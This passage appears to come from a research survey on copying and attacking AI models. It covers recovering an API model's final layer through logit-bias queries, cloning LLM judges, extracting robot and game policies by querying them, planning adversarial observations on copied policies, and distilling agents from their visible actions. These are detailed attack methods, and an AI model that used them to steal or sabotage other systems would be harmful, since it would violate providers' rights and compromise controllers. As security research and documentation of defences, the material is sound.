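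In practice, the scores contain rounding errors, so no response is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore looked for the point at which additional responses added nothing larger than rounding error. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, that point came at almost exactly 2,048 responses. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757. The official width is 768, but the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

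OpenAI's interface returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. By raising different tokens in turn, the researchers could bring each one into the top five and then subtract the boost. Finding the width of ada cost $1, and recovering the whole layer cost $4. For two versions of GPT-3.5, finding the width cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that recovering the full layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it.

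Carlini and colleagues left GPT-3.5's width out of their paper at OpenAI's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini's team warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The team had suggested removing the option to adjust scores, or refusing requests that combine it with visible log-probabilities, because having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not prevent the attack, since the best version without them still recovered the scores accurately, at 3.7 queries per score.

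The stolen layer is a small part of the model. In the LLaMA example, it would hold about 2% of the parameters (131 million of some 7 billion), and it can't write a sentence by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the shape of the recovered hidden states can reveal a narrow point in the layer below. This gives a clue to the model's design but falls far short of recovering its weights.

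### Copying a judge

More recent work has returned to copying behaviour, this time from current models. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) copies how large models judge other models' answers. Developers use these judges to rank systems, filter harmful text and supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, so a good copy would let its owner train other models without paying for every grade.

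The copier asks the judge only for marks out of ten. If the judge marks five answers to the same question, the copier can work out which answer in each pair the judge should prefer, so five marks give ten comparisons and a full ranking. The table shows how often a copy with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with each original on one of the two datasets.

| Original | Same mark | Within one mark | Same preference between two answers |
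|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 73.3% for marks counts any mark within one point as correct, and exact agreement in that case was 54%. The results for preferences are more impressive, because the judges' own marks matched their direct preferences only about 89% of the time on average. Even a copy that reproduced every mark would therefore not score much higher than the best one here.

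Sun and colleagues also chose their questions carefully, favouring ones that differed from earlier queries, left the copy uncertain or exposed a bias, such as a liking for long answers. Zhao and colleagues mainly credit well-chosen prompts for the fall in the number of queries that copying takes. But when Sun and colleagues chose questions at random, the copy of GPT-5.4 matched its preferences 74.0% of the time, compared with 78.3% for carefully chosen questions. A copier could therefore send an ordinary-looking mix of questions and lose only a few percentage points.

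Written reasons made a bigger difference. When GPT-5.4 explained each mark before giving it, agreement on preferences rose from 78.3% to 88.6%, although exact agreement on marks rose only from 36.1% to 38.5%. Some of that gain may not have come from GPT-5.4, because another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the reasons that accompanied the comparisons.

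## Game-playing and control policies copied from their actions

A copied agent's mistakes change what it sees next. If a copied driving agent steers slightly wide, its camera shows a view that is missing from the recordings of the original, so the copy is likely to make another mistake and drift further from what it learned. Researchers in imitation learning, who train systems to behave like an expert, measured this problem years before anyone used their methods to copy policies without permission.

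### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a copy disagrees with the original in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the original meets, that the task takes $T$ steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

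$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{original}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the copy can make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that a mistake can spoil. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some tasks the extra cost grows this fast.

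In the worst case, the copy cannot recover from a single mistake. A copy that agrees with the original on 99% of steps then completes 50 steps without a mistake in about 60% of its runs (0.99⁵⁰). The fourth column below counts every step from the first mistake onwards as lost.

| Steps in the task | Runs without a slip | Steps lost if each slip costs one step | Steps lost if the first slip is fatal | Upper limit, T²ε |
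|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 1.0 | 37.2 | 100 |

Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller on a human's steering in a kart-racing game, and it kept falling off the track even when they recorded more laps. The human's laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the agent being copied always jumped well before an obstacle, so a copy that ended up right against one often got stuck there.

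DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) adds situations that the training data lacks. The copier trains a first copy, lets it act, and queries the original for the action it would have taken in each situation the copy reached. The copier then adds these answers to the training data, retrains the copy and repeats the process. In a kart-racing game, with one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after fifteen.

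DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ now measures errors in the situations the copy itself reaches. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the original takes over immediately afterwards. If the original can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length, $T$, but if a wrong move is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

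A copier who has only a downloaded archive can't use DAgger, but may still do better than the 2010 bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the usual sum of −log probabilities, which reflects the copy's chance of reproducing a whole run. They proved that, for a given number of recorded runs, the copy's shortfall in performance grows only in proportion to $T$ if the original always acts the same way in the same situation and the copy uses one rule throughout. Without further assumptions, asking the original for corrections can't improve on this. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copies did no worse on longer tasks, after adjusting for the larger rewards available.

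The 99% example still holds because it starts from a given error rate, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how many recorded runs a copier needs to make errors rare. Their proof assumes the copy's type of model can represent the original exactly, which an outsider can't check. If the original acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return.

Robots are harder to copy than game players in one respect: their motor commands are continuous numbers, so a copy is nearly always slightly off, whereas it can exactly match a move chosen from a short list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look easy to control, while errors in copying discrete tokens grow at most polynomially. If the physical system is unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid exponential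 growth in every case. But plain cloning avoids it if the original's data covers a wide enough range of situations. A machine that performs its task almost identically every time may therefore be harder to copy than a less consistent one.

### A rough copy is enough to plan an attack

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, copied policies to sabotage the originals. The original policies were each trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm to play CartPole, a simulated game about balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The attacker recorded between 1,000 and 5,000 steps of play (5,000 steps is ten full-length games), could see the rewards, and had a replica of the game to practise in. Behzadan and Hsu stopped training the copies before the copies could play optimally.

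They first used each copy to decide when to interfere with the original. A second system used the copy's estimate of the worst action to learn when a false observation would do the most harm. With an average of six to eleven false observations per game, it lowered the originals' scores by 478 to 491 points out of a possible 500. However, the experiment assumed that every false observation made the original take the action the attacker wanted.

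The other experiment tested whether an attacker can use the copy to manipulate the original. The attacker searched for small changes to an observation that altered the copy's action, then showed the original that altered observation. The table gives the average number of times per 500-step game that the original also changed its action.

| Original's training algorithm | Copy from 1,000 steps | Copy from 2,500 steps | Copy from 5,000 steps |
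|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO2 | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

The best copies let the attacker change the original's action on about a third of steps. Policies trained separately on the same game can also share weaknesses, though, and Behzadan and Hsu didn't test altered observations made using a policy that had copied nothing, so the table can't show how much of the effect depended on copying. But success rose with the number of recorded steps for all three originals, which suggests that copying contributed.

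### Working out the training method first

In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) gave their copier less information. It received the game's states and the original's actions, but not the action probabilities or the name of the algorithm that had trained the original. They suspected that not knowing the algorithm would matter, because different algorithms produce policies that behave differently.

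To identify the algorithm, the researchers trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 action sequences from each policy, and trained a classifier on these sequences. On CartPole, the classifier identified the right algorithm for 82.4% of test sequences, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 54% for one algorithm to 99% for another. The test was somewhat easy because the sequences were split at random, so the classifier had probably seen other sequences from the same policies. But the classifier's average accuracy was still between 72% and 80% on policies trained with different settings or an extra network layer.

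The copier then used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. One plays the game, and the other is trained to distinguish its play from the original's. The first network improves until the second can no longer tell the two kinds of play apart. Because the copy practises in the game, it learns from situations that its own mistakes create, which plain cloning doesn't allow.

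The copy could match the original's score when the copier used the right algorithm, though this sometimes took several attempts, and it rarely did so with the wrong one. For one type of original, the copy's action probabilities were very close to the original's on 97% of the states tested. In the paper's introduction, the researchers claim such results "for various tasks and algorithms", but they measured how well the copies imitated the originals only on CartPole, with two algorithms.

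Chen and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch with the original's algorithm. These behaved quite differently from the original, although the same kind of training produces policies that play well. So in a simple game, a copier who has the game and its scoring rules can train a good player without the original. Copying makes the new player behave more like the original, and they estimate that the imitation stage takes about as many resources as training a new model.

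An attacker can use a faithful copy to develop attacks on the original agent. In the Atari game Pong, altered observations developed on a copy trained with the original's algorithm worked against the original more often than those developed on policies trained with other algorithms. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of imitation from the benefit of knowing the algorithm.

In a final test, the originals carried a watermark made up of prescribed responses to states that never come up in normal play. The copies played as well as the originals but didn't reproduce the watermark, because the copier's record contained none of those states.

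### Copying a controller from queries alone

Both of these attacks required access to the game. In *Stealthy Imitation*, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024) considered an attacker who can send queries to a controller over a network but can't see or simulate the machine it controls, and doesn't know what the inputs mean. Pixel values always lie between 0 and 255, but a controller may take joint angles, speeds and temperatures, each on its own scale, so the attacker has to work out which values are realistic.

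The original learned complicated responses to the situations it meets in operation, but far from them its behaviour tends to be simpler and easier to copy. The attack therefore uses hard-to-imitate answers as a sign that queries are realistic. Zhuang and colleagues checked this with 600 trial sets of queries. In all three simulated robots they tested, the original was harder to imitate when the queries were closer to real operating conditions (rank correlations between difficulty and distance from those conditions were −0.78 to −0.84).

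The copier starts by drawing every input from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and trains a rough copy on the original's answers. A second network then learns to tell the copy's actions from the original's, and gives each query $s$ a score $r$ that is high where the two are easy to tell apart. The next round of queries uses a new mean,

$$\mu' = \frac{\sum r\,s}{\sum r},$$

and a standard deviation weighted in the same way. Suppose that three queries set one input to −1, 0 and 2 and score 1, 1 and 4. The new mean is (−1 + 0 + 8)/6, or about 1.17, so the next queries move towards the value where the copy did worst. After many rounds, the copier picks the set of queries that was hardest to imitate, collects more answers like those, and trains the final copy by ordinary cloning.

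The table shows the results after 50 million queries, with and without a countermeasure the researchers tested. Return is the total reward a policy earns in a run.

| Simulated robot | Copy's return as a share of the original's | Same, with the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 47% | 4% |

On Hopper, the copy had already reached 97% after five million queries. At 100 answers a second, that would take about 14 hours, and 50 million would take nearly six days. Sampling inputs around typical values gives the copier a wide range of situations, which may help explain why plain cloning worked so well despite the problem of growing errors.

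Zhuang and colleagues also copied robot-arm policies that independent developers had published online. They call this test real-world robot policy stealing, but the arm was also simulated. With ten million queries, the copy matched the original at reaching for a target and earned about 70% of the original's return at picking up and placing an object, but only 21% at sliding an object to a target. In the sliding task, the arm acts mainly at the start and then waits for the object to arrive, so most of what the copy learned had no effect on the outcome. The researchers deliberately started these attacks from a wrong guess about the inputs, because the usual starting guess happened to be nearly right already.

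The countermeasure is for the original agent to respond with a random action whenever an input falls outside the range it encountered in training. Refusing to respond would show the copier where that range ends. Random actions mislead the copier because it takes hard-to-imitate actions as a sign that an input is realistic, and random ones are the hardest to imitate. With the countermeasure in place, the copier's estimate of the inputs ended up slightly less accurate than it was at the start.

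The countermeasure doesn't harm honest use as long as every real input stays within the training range. On a physical machine, though, a faulty sensor or a freak gust of wind could push an input outside that range, and the resulting random movement would be dangerous. The countermeasure also doesn't protect against a copier who already has recordings of normal operation, since those contain only inputs within the range.

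### What a policy reveals about where it was trained

A policy's actions can also reveal details of the environment it was trained in. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, trained a policy to cross a small grid with obstacles, then removed the obstacles. The policy still followed its old path around where they had been, because it had memorised the map.

They then tried to reconstruct floor plans from policies trained to navigate them. The attacker knew where the goal was and some construction rules, such as that walls were one cell thick, but not where the walls stood. A search program generated candidate plans, trained an agent on each, and kept the plans whose agents acted most like the original. It then combined and altered those plans and repeated the process. Across 20 plans of 7 × 7 cells, the search got 95.8% of cells right (about two wrong per plan) when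 the attacker could see the probability of each action, and 89.6% (about five wrong) when the attacker could see only the chosen action. Trying plans at random got 69% and 61% right.

In another test, the attacker had to pick a policy's training conditions from a list, by running the policy under each condition and comparing its scores. For a driving simulator, it was 94.3% accurate at identifying which of five levels of road friction the policy had trained on. The friction level could hint at the road surface or the weather. For three simulated walking robots, it was 81% to 89% accurate at picking the right body or starting conditions from six or nine options. Someone with a faithful copy could presumably do this without sending the original any more queries.

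Pan and colleagues expect policies that work in many environments to leak less, because they don't depend on memorising one. This probably helps large robot models trained on varied data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies whether an attacker can nonetheless tell if a particular recording was in such a model's training data.

### From simulators to deployed machines

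None of the three copying attacks involved a physical machine, and in two of them the attacker saw the full state of the game. Someone watching a delivery robot in the street sees it move, but not the sensor readings that led to each movement. CartPole's state is only four numbers, whereas a modern robot works from camera images. Chen's copier needed only computing time to practise in the game, but practising on a real machine is slow and can break it.

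*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes the three attacks and notes that work on extracting such policies is still limited. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists copying through queries among the threats to self-driving cars, but its inclusion in that list is not evidence that the attack works on a real car.

Newer robots, however, may be easier to query. Many use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers can offer these models through an interface, as they do with language models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies an attacker with this access, who sends images and instructions and sees only the predicted actions. Starting from an openly available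 robot model might also save a copier many queries, as pre-trained models did for copied classifiers and language models.

Using a rough copy to attack an agent seems likely to carry over sooner than replacing the agent with a copy, because the attacker only needs to find some situations in which the agent fails. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) fits three models to just 20 recorded episodes, then uses the models to prepare attacks on controllers trained to avoid unsafe behaviour while driving simulated cars or flying simulated drones.

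Spoiling the recordings with noise or random behaviour was an unreliable defence. On one drone task, it weakened the attack in 14 of 15 tests, to between 15% and 70% of its former strength. On another, it sometimes made the attack up to 25 times more harmful. Hardening the controller worked better. On one car task, it cut the unsafe behaviour caused by the attack to less than a hundredth. But hardened controllers performed worse at their tasks, and on one drone task the return fell from 1,137 to 553.

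An attacker may not always need a copy of the target robot's policy. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) transferred attacks between cloned policies for robot arms without access to the target's weights. The largest drops in task success ranged from 88% to 100% across three tasks. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also cites work in which attacks transfer from one robot model to another. If a public model shares enough of the target's weaknesses, preventing people from copying the target won't stop these attacks.

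## Language-model agents copied by training on their visible actions

Closed providers hide most of an agent's reasoning, so a copier may have to learn from the agent's actions alone. Kopiczko and colleagues tested whether training on actions alone is enough to teach a weaker model to carry out long tasks.

One of the two benchmarks is AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, such as Spotify and Venmo, which the agent operates by writing short pieces of Python. In one task, the agent has to count the Venmo friends the user has made since the start of March. To do this, it has to find the password, log in and work out which function lists friends. The test has 168 tasks, with up to 50 steps for each.

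SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, and in this experiment it has up to 75 steps to write a fix. A fix counts only if it passes every test, including tests that passed before the change and should still pass (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Master*).

### Training with the reasoning left blank

The originals were Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model whose full reasoning the researchers could read, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose reasoning is hidden. The copies started as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, models with 4 and 32 billion parameters that reason well about single questions but complete few long tasks.

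In ordinary distillation from a reasoning model, the copier puts the original's reasoning in a marked-off block before each action and trains the copy to reproduce both. Kopiczko and colleagues left the block empty and trained the copy only on the action. They supplied the empty block as part of the history, so the copy didn't learn to leave it empty.

Training on a new task can damage a model's existing abilities. To limit this, the researchers saved 1,000 of each starting model's own responses to mathematics, chat and instruction-following prompts. They mixed these into the training and penalised the copy if its predictions on them drifted from the starting model's. Training minimised

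$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i}\log p_{\text{copy}}(y_i \mid h_i) + \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{j}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid h_j)\,\|\,p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid h_j)\big).$$

The first term is the cloning loss, averaged over the $N_t$ tokens $y_i$ in the recorded actions. The second is the drift penalty, averaged over the $N_r$ tokens in the saved responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the starting model gives the next word a 60% chance of being "wait" and a 40% chance of being "so". If the copy gives each word 50%, the penalty at that point is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. If the copy gives "wait" only 10% and "so" 90%, the penalty is about 0.75. The penalty uses the starting model's probabilities, not the original's, so it doesn't require special access to a closed model.

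### What the copies learned

The researchers then let the copies reason again during the tests. The training still had an effect, even though every training example had shown an action after an empty reasoning block. The researchers call this cross-format transfer. The table also includes copies trained on each action together with a short summary of the original's reasoning. "Gap closed" is the copy's gain over the starting model as a share of the original's lead over that model.

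| Test | Original (its score) | Copy | Before | Actions only | With summaries | Gap closed, actions only | Gap closed, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Qwen3.6-27B (60.7%) | 4B | 7.3% | 17.9% | 34.5% | 20% | 51% |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.6-27B (60.7%) | 32B | 11.5% | 25.4% | 29.8% | 28% | 37% |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna (89.3%) | 4B | 7.3% | 35.1% | 48.2% | 34% | 50% |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna (89.3%) | 32B | 11.5% | 44.4% | 59.1% | 42% | 61% |
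| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-27B (69.3%) | 4B | 2.7% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 4% | 19% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-27B (69.3%) | 32B | 5.8% | 14.3% | 21.7% | 13% | 25% |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.6 Luna (88.2%) | 4B | 2.7% | 18.0% | 27.8% | 18% | 29% |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.6 Luna (88.2%) | 32B | 5.8% | 27.8% | 35.2% | 27% | 36% |

The AppWorld copies learned from just 270 trajectories, three for each of 90 training tasks. Both originals supplied the same number, so the copies of Luna did better because its demonstrations were better. The comparison between originals is less fair on SWE-bench, where Qwen3.6-27B supplied 250 trajectories and Luna supplied 2,970, which were the attempts that solved their task out of 4,000. The researchers also trained each SWE-bench copy of Luna only once, but trained the other copies three times.

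The copies trained on actions kept their own way of reasoning. In the first two turns of each AppWorld task, the 4B copy of Qwen3.6-27B always began its reasoning with "Okay", as it had before training. It still used "Wait" in 90% of these passages, compared with 98% before. A copy trained on the original's full reasoning began 85% of its passages with "The user", much as the original does. That copy was trained under the same drift penalty, so the empty block, not the penalty, probably preserved the style of the copies trained on actions.

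The copy also needed this reasoning to succeed. When the researchers turned it off in the 32B copy trained on Qwen3.6-27B's actions and summaries, the copy's SWE-bench score fell from 21.7% to 5.1%, about what it had been before training. They suggest that small models may fail at long tasks because they carry them out badly, even when they reason well about each step. If so, training on the recorded actions would teach them the execution they lacked. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) reports that, conversely, training agents on written reasoning also improved the actions they chose without reasoning first.

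### Penalties, summaries and comments

The drift penalty mattered less than the design suggests. The 4B copy trained on Qwen3.6-27B's actions scored 17.9% on AppWorld with the penalty and 14.3% without it, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. On the AIME maths competition, it scored 71.7% with the penalty and 71.1% without it, compared with 74.7% before training. The penalty helped more when the copy trained on full reasoning, raising the AIME score from 68.9% to 74.2%. But the saved responses had to come from outside the task. When they came from the starting model's own AppWorld attempts, the action-trained copy stayed at 7.3%, because the penalty preserved the behaviour that training was supposed to change.

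The summaries for Qwen3.6-27B were one or two sentences long, and those for Luna were the ones OpenAI's interface returns. Copies trained on summaries scored higher than copies trained on full reasoning, but the difference was statistically significant only for the 4B copy on SWE-bench (15.1% against 3.9%). The copy never wrote a summary during the AppWorld tests, so the summaries must have helped by changing how it reasons and acts. Their content also mattered, since shuffling them so that each action had a summary from a different step lowered the 4B copy's AppWorld score from 34.5% to 23.0%.

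A copier who has no summaries may be able to generate substitutes. The researchers used Qwen3.6-27B to generate an explanation of each action from the task, the last observation and the action itself, without its earlier reasoning. Training on these explanations raised the 4B copy to 29.0%. The gain over training on actions alone was about two-thirds of the gain from real summaries. The test favoured the copier because the explanations came from the model being copied.

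Agents also often comment on their work in the text users see, and training on these comments can make a copy worse. Kopiczko and colleagues removed them from the training data. When they kept the comments in, the 4B copy trained on Luna's actions scored 5.6% on AppWorld, compared with 35.1% without them.

### More runs, successful runs and practice

With far more data, copies can get much closer to the original. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter copy on 313,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight coding model without a separate reasoning stage. In 300,000 of these runs, the original couldn't execute the project's code and had to find a fix by reading it. The copy solved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.6% for the original. Song and colleagues give the starting model's score as 6.2%, so copying closed about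 88% of the gap between the starting model and the original. Most of the gain came from a small part of the data, however. A 14-billion-parameter copy scored 42.1% when trained on runs from 4,000 tasks and 49.1% when trained on runs from 150,000.

Most developers who train coding agents this way discard failed runs, according to *FailForge* (2026). Song and colleagues did so and raised the same starting model from 6.2% to 57.8% with about 60,000 training examples. They also left out tasks that the originals solved on every attempt. When they kept those tasks, the copy reached 54.2%, so training on very easy tasks seems to help little.

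Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, found the opposite effect when they filtered for success. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The copy scored 12.4% when trained on all 264,207 runs in one dataset and 5.1% when trained on only the 83,448 successful ones. They suggest that, as Luo and colleagues warned, removing failures also removes examples of recovery. But filtering also removed more than two-thirds of the data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having less data from the effect of losing those examples.

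A copier can improve the copy further by reinforcement learning on tasks that have automatic tests. This raised the score of Song and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter copy from 57.8% to 61.4%, and that of a smaller copy from 27.6% to 33.4%. The larger copy improved more when it attempted each task eight times and another model chose the most promising fix, scoring 70.2% without reinforcement learning and 70.8% with it.

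Practice alone can also produce much of the improvement. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the original.

| Training | Travel planning | Shop customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Cloning actions | 29.8% | 12.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 27.5% | 23.9% |
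| Cloning actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 23.5% |
| Cloning reasoning and actions, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with the original's actions as hints | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| The original | 45.0% | 51.3% |

On customer-service tasks, cloning the actions before reinforcement learning worked no better than reinforcement learning alone. The same kind of record was much more useful as a source of hints. The model attempts a training task while it can see information about the original's actions, and training then makes its successful attempts more likely both with the hint and without it. The model gets no hints during the test. This method lets the model work out its own reasoning for actions that are known to succeed, which may be why it did better than cloning even when the cloned record included the original's reasoning.

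### From small copies to frontier agents

Anyone who just wanted a capable agent would have done better to download Qwen3.6-27B than to copy Luna. Qwen3.6-27B solved 69.3% of SWE-bench Verified in the same harness, while the best copy of Luna solved 35.2%. Even on AppWorld, Qwen3.6-27B was slightly ahead, at 60.7% against 59.1%. A serious copier would presumably start from a model like Qwen3.6-27B, which trails Luna by 19 points on SWE-bench. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't test whether training on Luna's actions could close that gap, which is the most important experiment for copying at the frontier.

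Gains may also be easier to get from a very low starting point. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave only about 10 responses per SWE-bench task, compared with 44 for Qwen3.6-27B, so some of what the copies learned may have been to keep working and use the tools properly, which a strong model can already do. Weak agents can also improve a great deal without copying a stronger model. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter agent that went from 11.4% to 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified by learning from its own attempts.

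Other evidence suggests that copying works better with stronger starting models. Pi and colleagues' three final copies of DeepSeek-V3.2, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, closed 29%, 47% and 69% of the gap to the original's score of 38.2%. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, the larger copy also closed more of the gap than the smaller one in all four comparisons that used actions alone. A developer slightly behind the frontier could therefore plausibly gain from copying a leading agent, though none of these results measures how much.

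Copying is less likely to take a developer past the leader. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that the original's performance partly limits that of their copies. *SERA* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning works badly when a model is too weak to succeed often, but may be the only way to improve the most capable models. Copying can give a weaker model the early successes it needs, but its developer then has to do the same expensive training as everyone else.

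How well the copies handle longer tasks is also unclear, because the SWE-bench runs here stopped after 75 steps. The 32B copy trained on Qwen3.6-27B's actions used up its text allowance in 62% of its SWE-bench runs, compared with 15% for the original. It may have learned many of the right actions without learning to finish efficiently.

Developers are already collecting the records needed to copy frontier agents. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which documents a model for mathematics and search, lists 11,653 command-line runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the model's training data, 3,165 of them unsuccessful. Claude's reasoning was visible on only some turns. The data also included 10,656 runs by another model, GLM-5.2, so the trained model's overall scores can't show how much it learned from Claude.

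## A weaker agent given a stronger agent's skill from one observed run

All the copies described so far required training a model. Lyu and colleagues used one recorded run of the stronger agent for each type of task to change the weaker agent's written instructions, and left its model, harness and tools unchanged.

These instructions were skill files, which can also include scripts, templates or worked examples. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), expert-curated skill files raised the average pass rate of 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. Skill files are an obvious target for copiers because they are ordinary files that can be moved from one agent to another.

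### The skill execution gap

A copier who gets hold of the original's skill files still doesn't have its ability. Write $C(A,K)$ for the capability of an agent $A$ with skill files $K$, meaning its expected success rate on a family of tasks. Lyu and colleagues call the difference that remains when both agents have the same files the skill execution gap:

$$C(\text{original},K)-C(\text{weaker agent},K)=76.10\%-30.64\%=45.46\text{ points}.$$

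The first figure is an average over four originals. The weaker agent was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, running in a harness called OpenHands. It passed 21.13% of tasks without any skill files, so the files closed only about a sixth of the gap between it and the originals. The best alternative tested was Trace2Skill, an existing method that writes skills from recorded runs, at 34.96%.

The files help so little because they leave out steps that a strong agent takes without being told, such as checking an intermediate result. They can even do harm. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave weaker agents skills that worked well for a stronger one. In six of the eight settings tested, the weaker agent did worse with the skill than without it.

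### From one run to written steps

For each type of task, Lyu and colleagues started from an example that the weaker agent failed even with the skill files. They ran the original agent on the same example until it succeeded, which took one attempt on average. A third model, the helper (usually OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol), then used the records to rewrite the instructions.

The helper first turns the original agent's run into a general outline by grouping the actions into stages, replacing specific file names and values with references to the task's inputs, and noting what should be true at the end of each stage. The weaker agent then attempts the example five times with this outline added to its files.

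Next, the helper compares the failed attempts with the original's run. Many differences don't matter, and some errors follow from earlier ones, so the helper tries to find the missing or badly executed step that caused the failure. It gives priority to problems that recur across the five attempts. It then writes that step into the instructions, including when to do it, how to check it and what to do if the check fails. If the weaker agent still gets the step wrong, the helper breaks it into smaller ones. The process can run for five rounds without querying the original again.

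One task is to measure how closely economic series move together over the business cycle. The original's skill file lists five broad steps: clean the data, adjust for inflation, take logarithms, remove the long-term trend and compute the statistics. It doesn't mention that quarterly tables may print the year only in the first row for that year. The original filled in the missing years correctly, but the weaker agent misaligned the data.

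Suppose a table lists 100, 104, 108 and 112 for the four quarters of 2023 but shows the year only in the first row. The average for 2023 is 106, but an agent that skips the unlabelled rows gets 100. The rewritten file has instructions to carry the last printed year forward and to check that every year has each of its four quarters exactly once. It also has instructions for matching each value with the right year's price index. The weaker agent didn't take these simple steps unprompted.

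### Results across eight pairings

Lyu and colleagues took 20 task types from SkillsBench, including filling in court forms, comparing a PDF with a spreadsheet and controlling heating and ventilation. Each type came with one example, which they used to write the instructions. To test the instructions, they generated 29 variations of each example, making 600 examples in total, and ran every test example three times. Both weaker agents used OpenHands, one with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the other with Gemma 4-31B. With the original's unmodified files, these agents passed 30.64% and 35.59% of the tests respectively.

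| Original | Original's pass rate | Qwen agent with rewritten files | Gemma agent with rewritten files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.82% | 75.16% | 78.29% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 80.44% | 72.80% | 70.77% |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.51% | 80.16% | 83.72% |
| OpenHands with MiniMax M3 | 69.61% | 71.94% | 73.91% |

In five of the eight pairings, the weaker agent beat the original it had learned from. It was working from better instructions, so this doesn't mean it had become the better agent. When Lan and colleagues gave a strong agent a skill file they had rewritten for a weak one, the strong agent's success rate at editing spreadsheets rose from 67.5% to at least 76.5%. The originals in the table would probably also have improved with the rewritten files.

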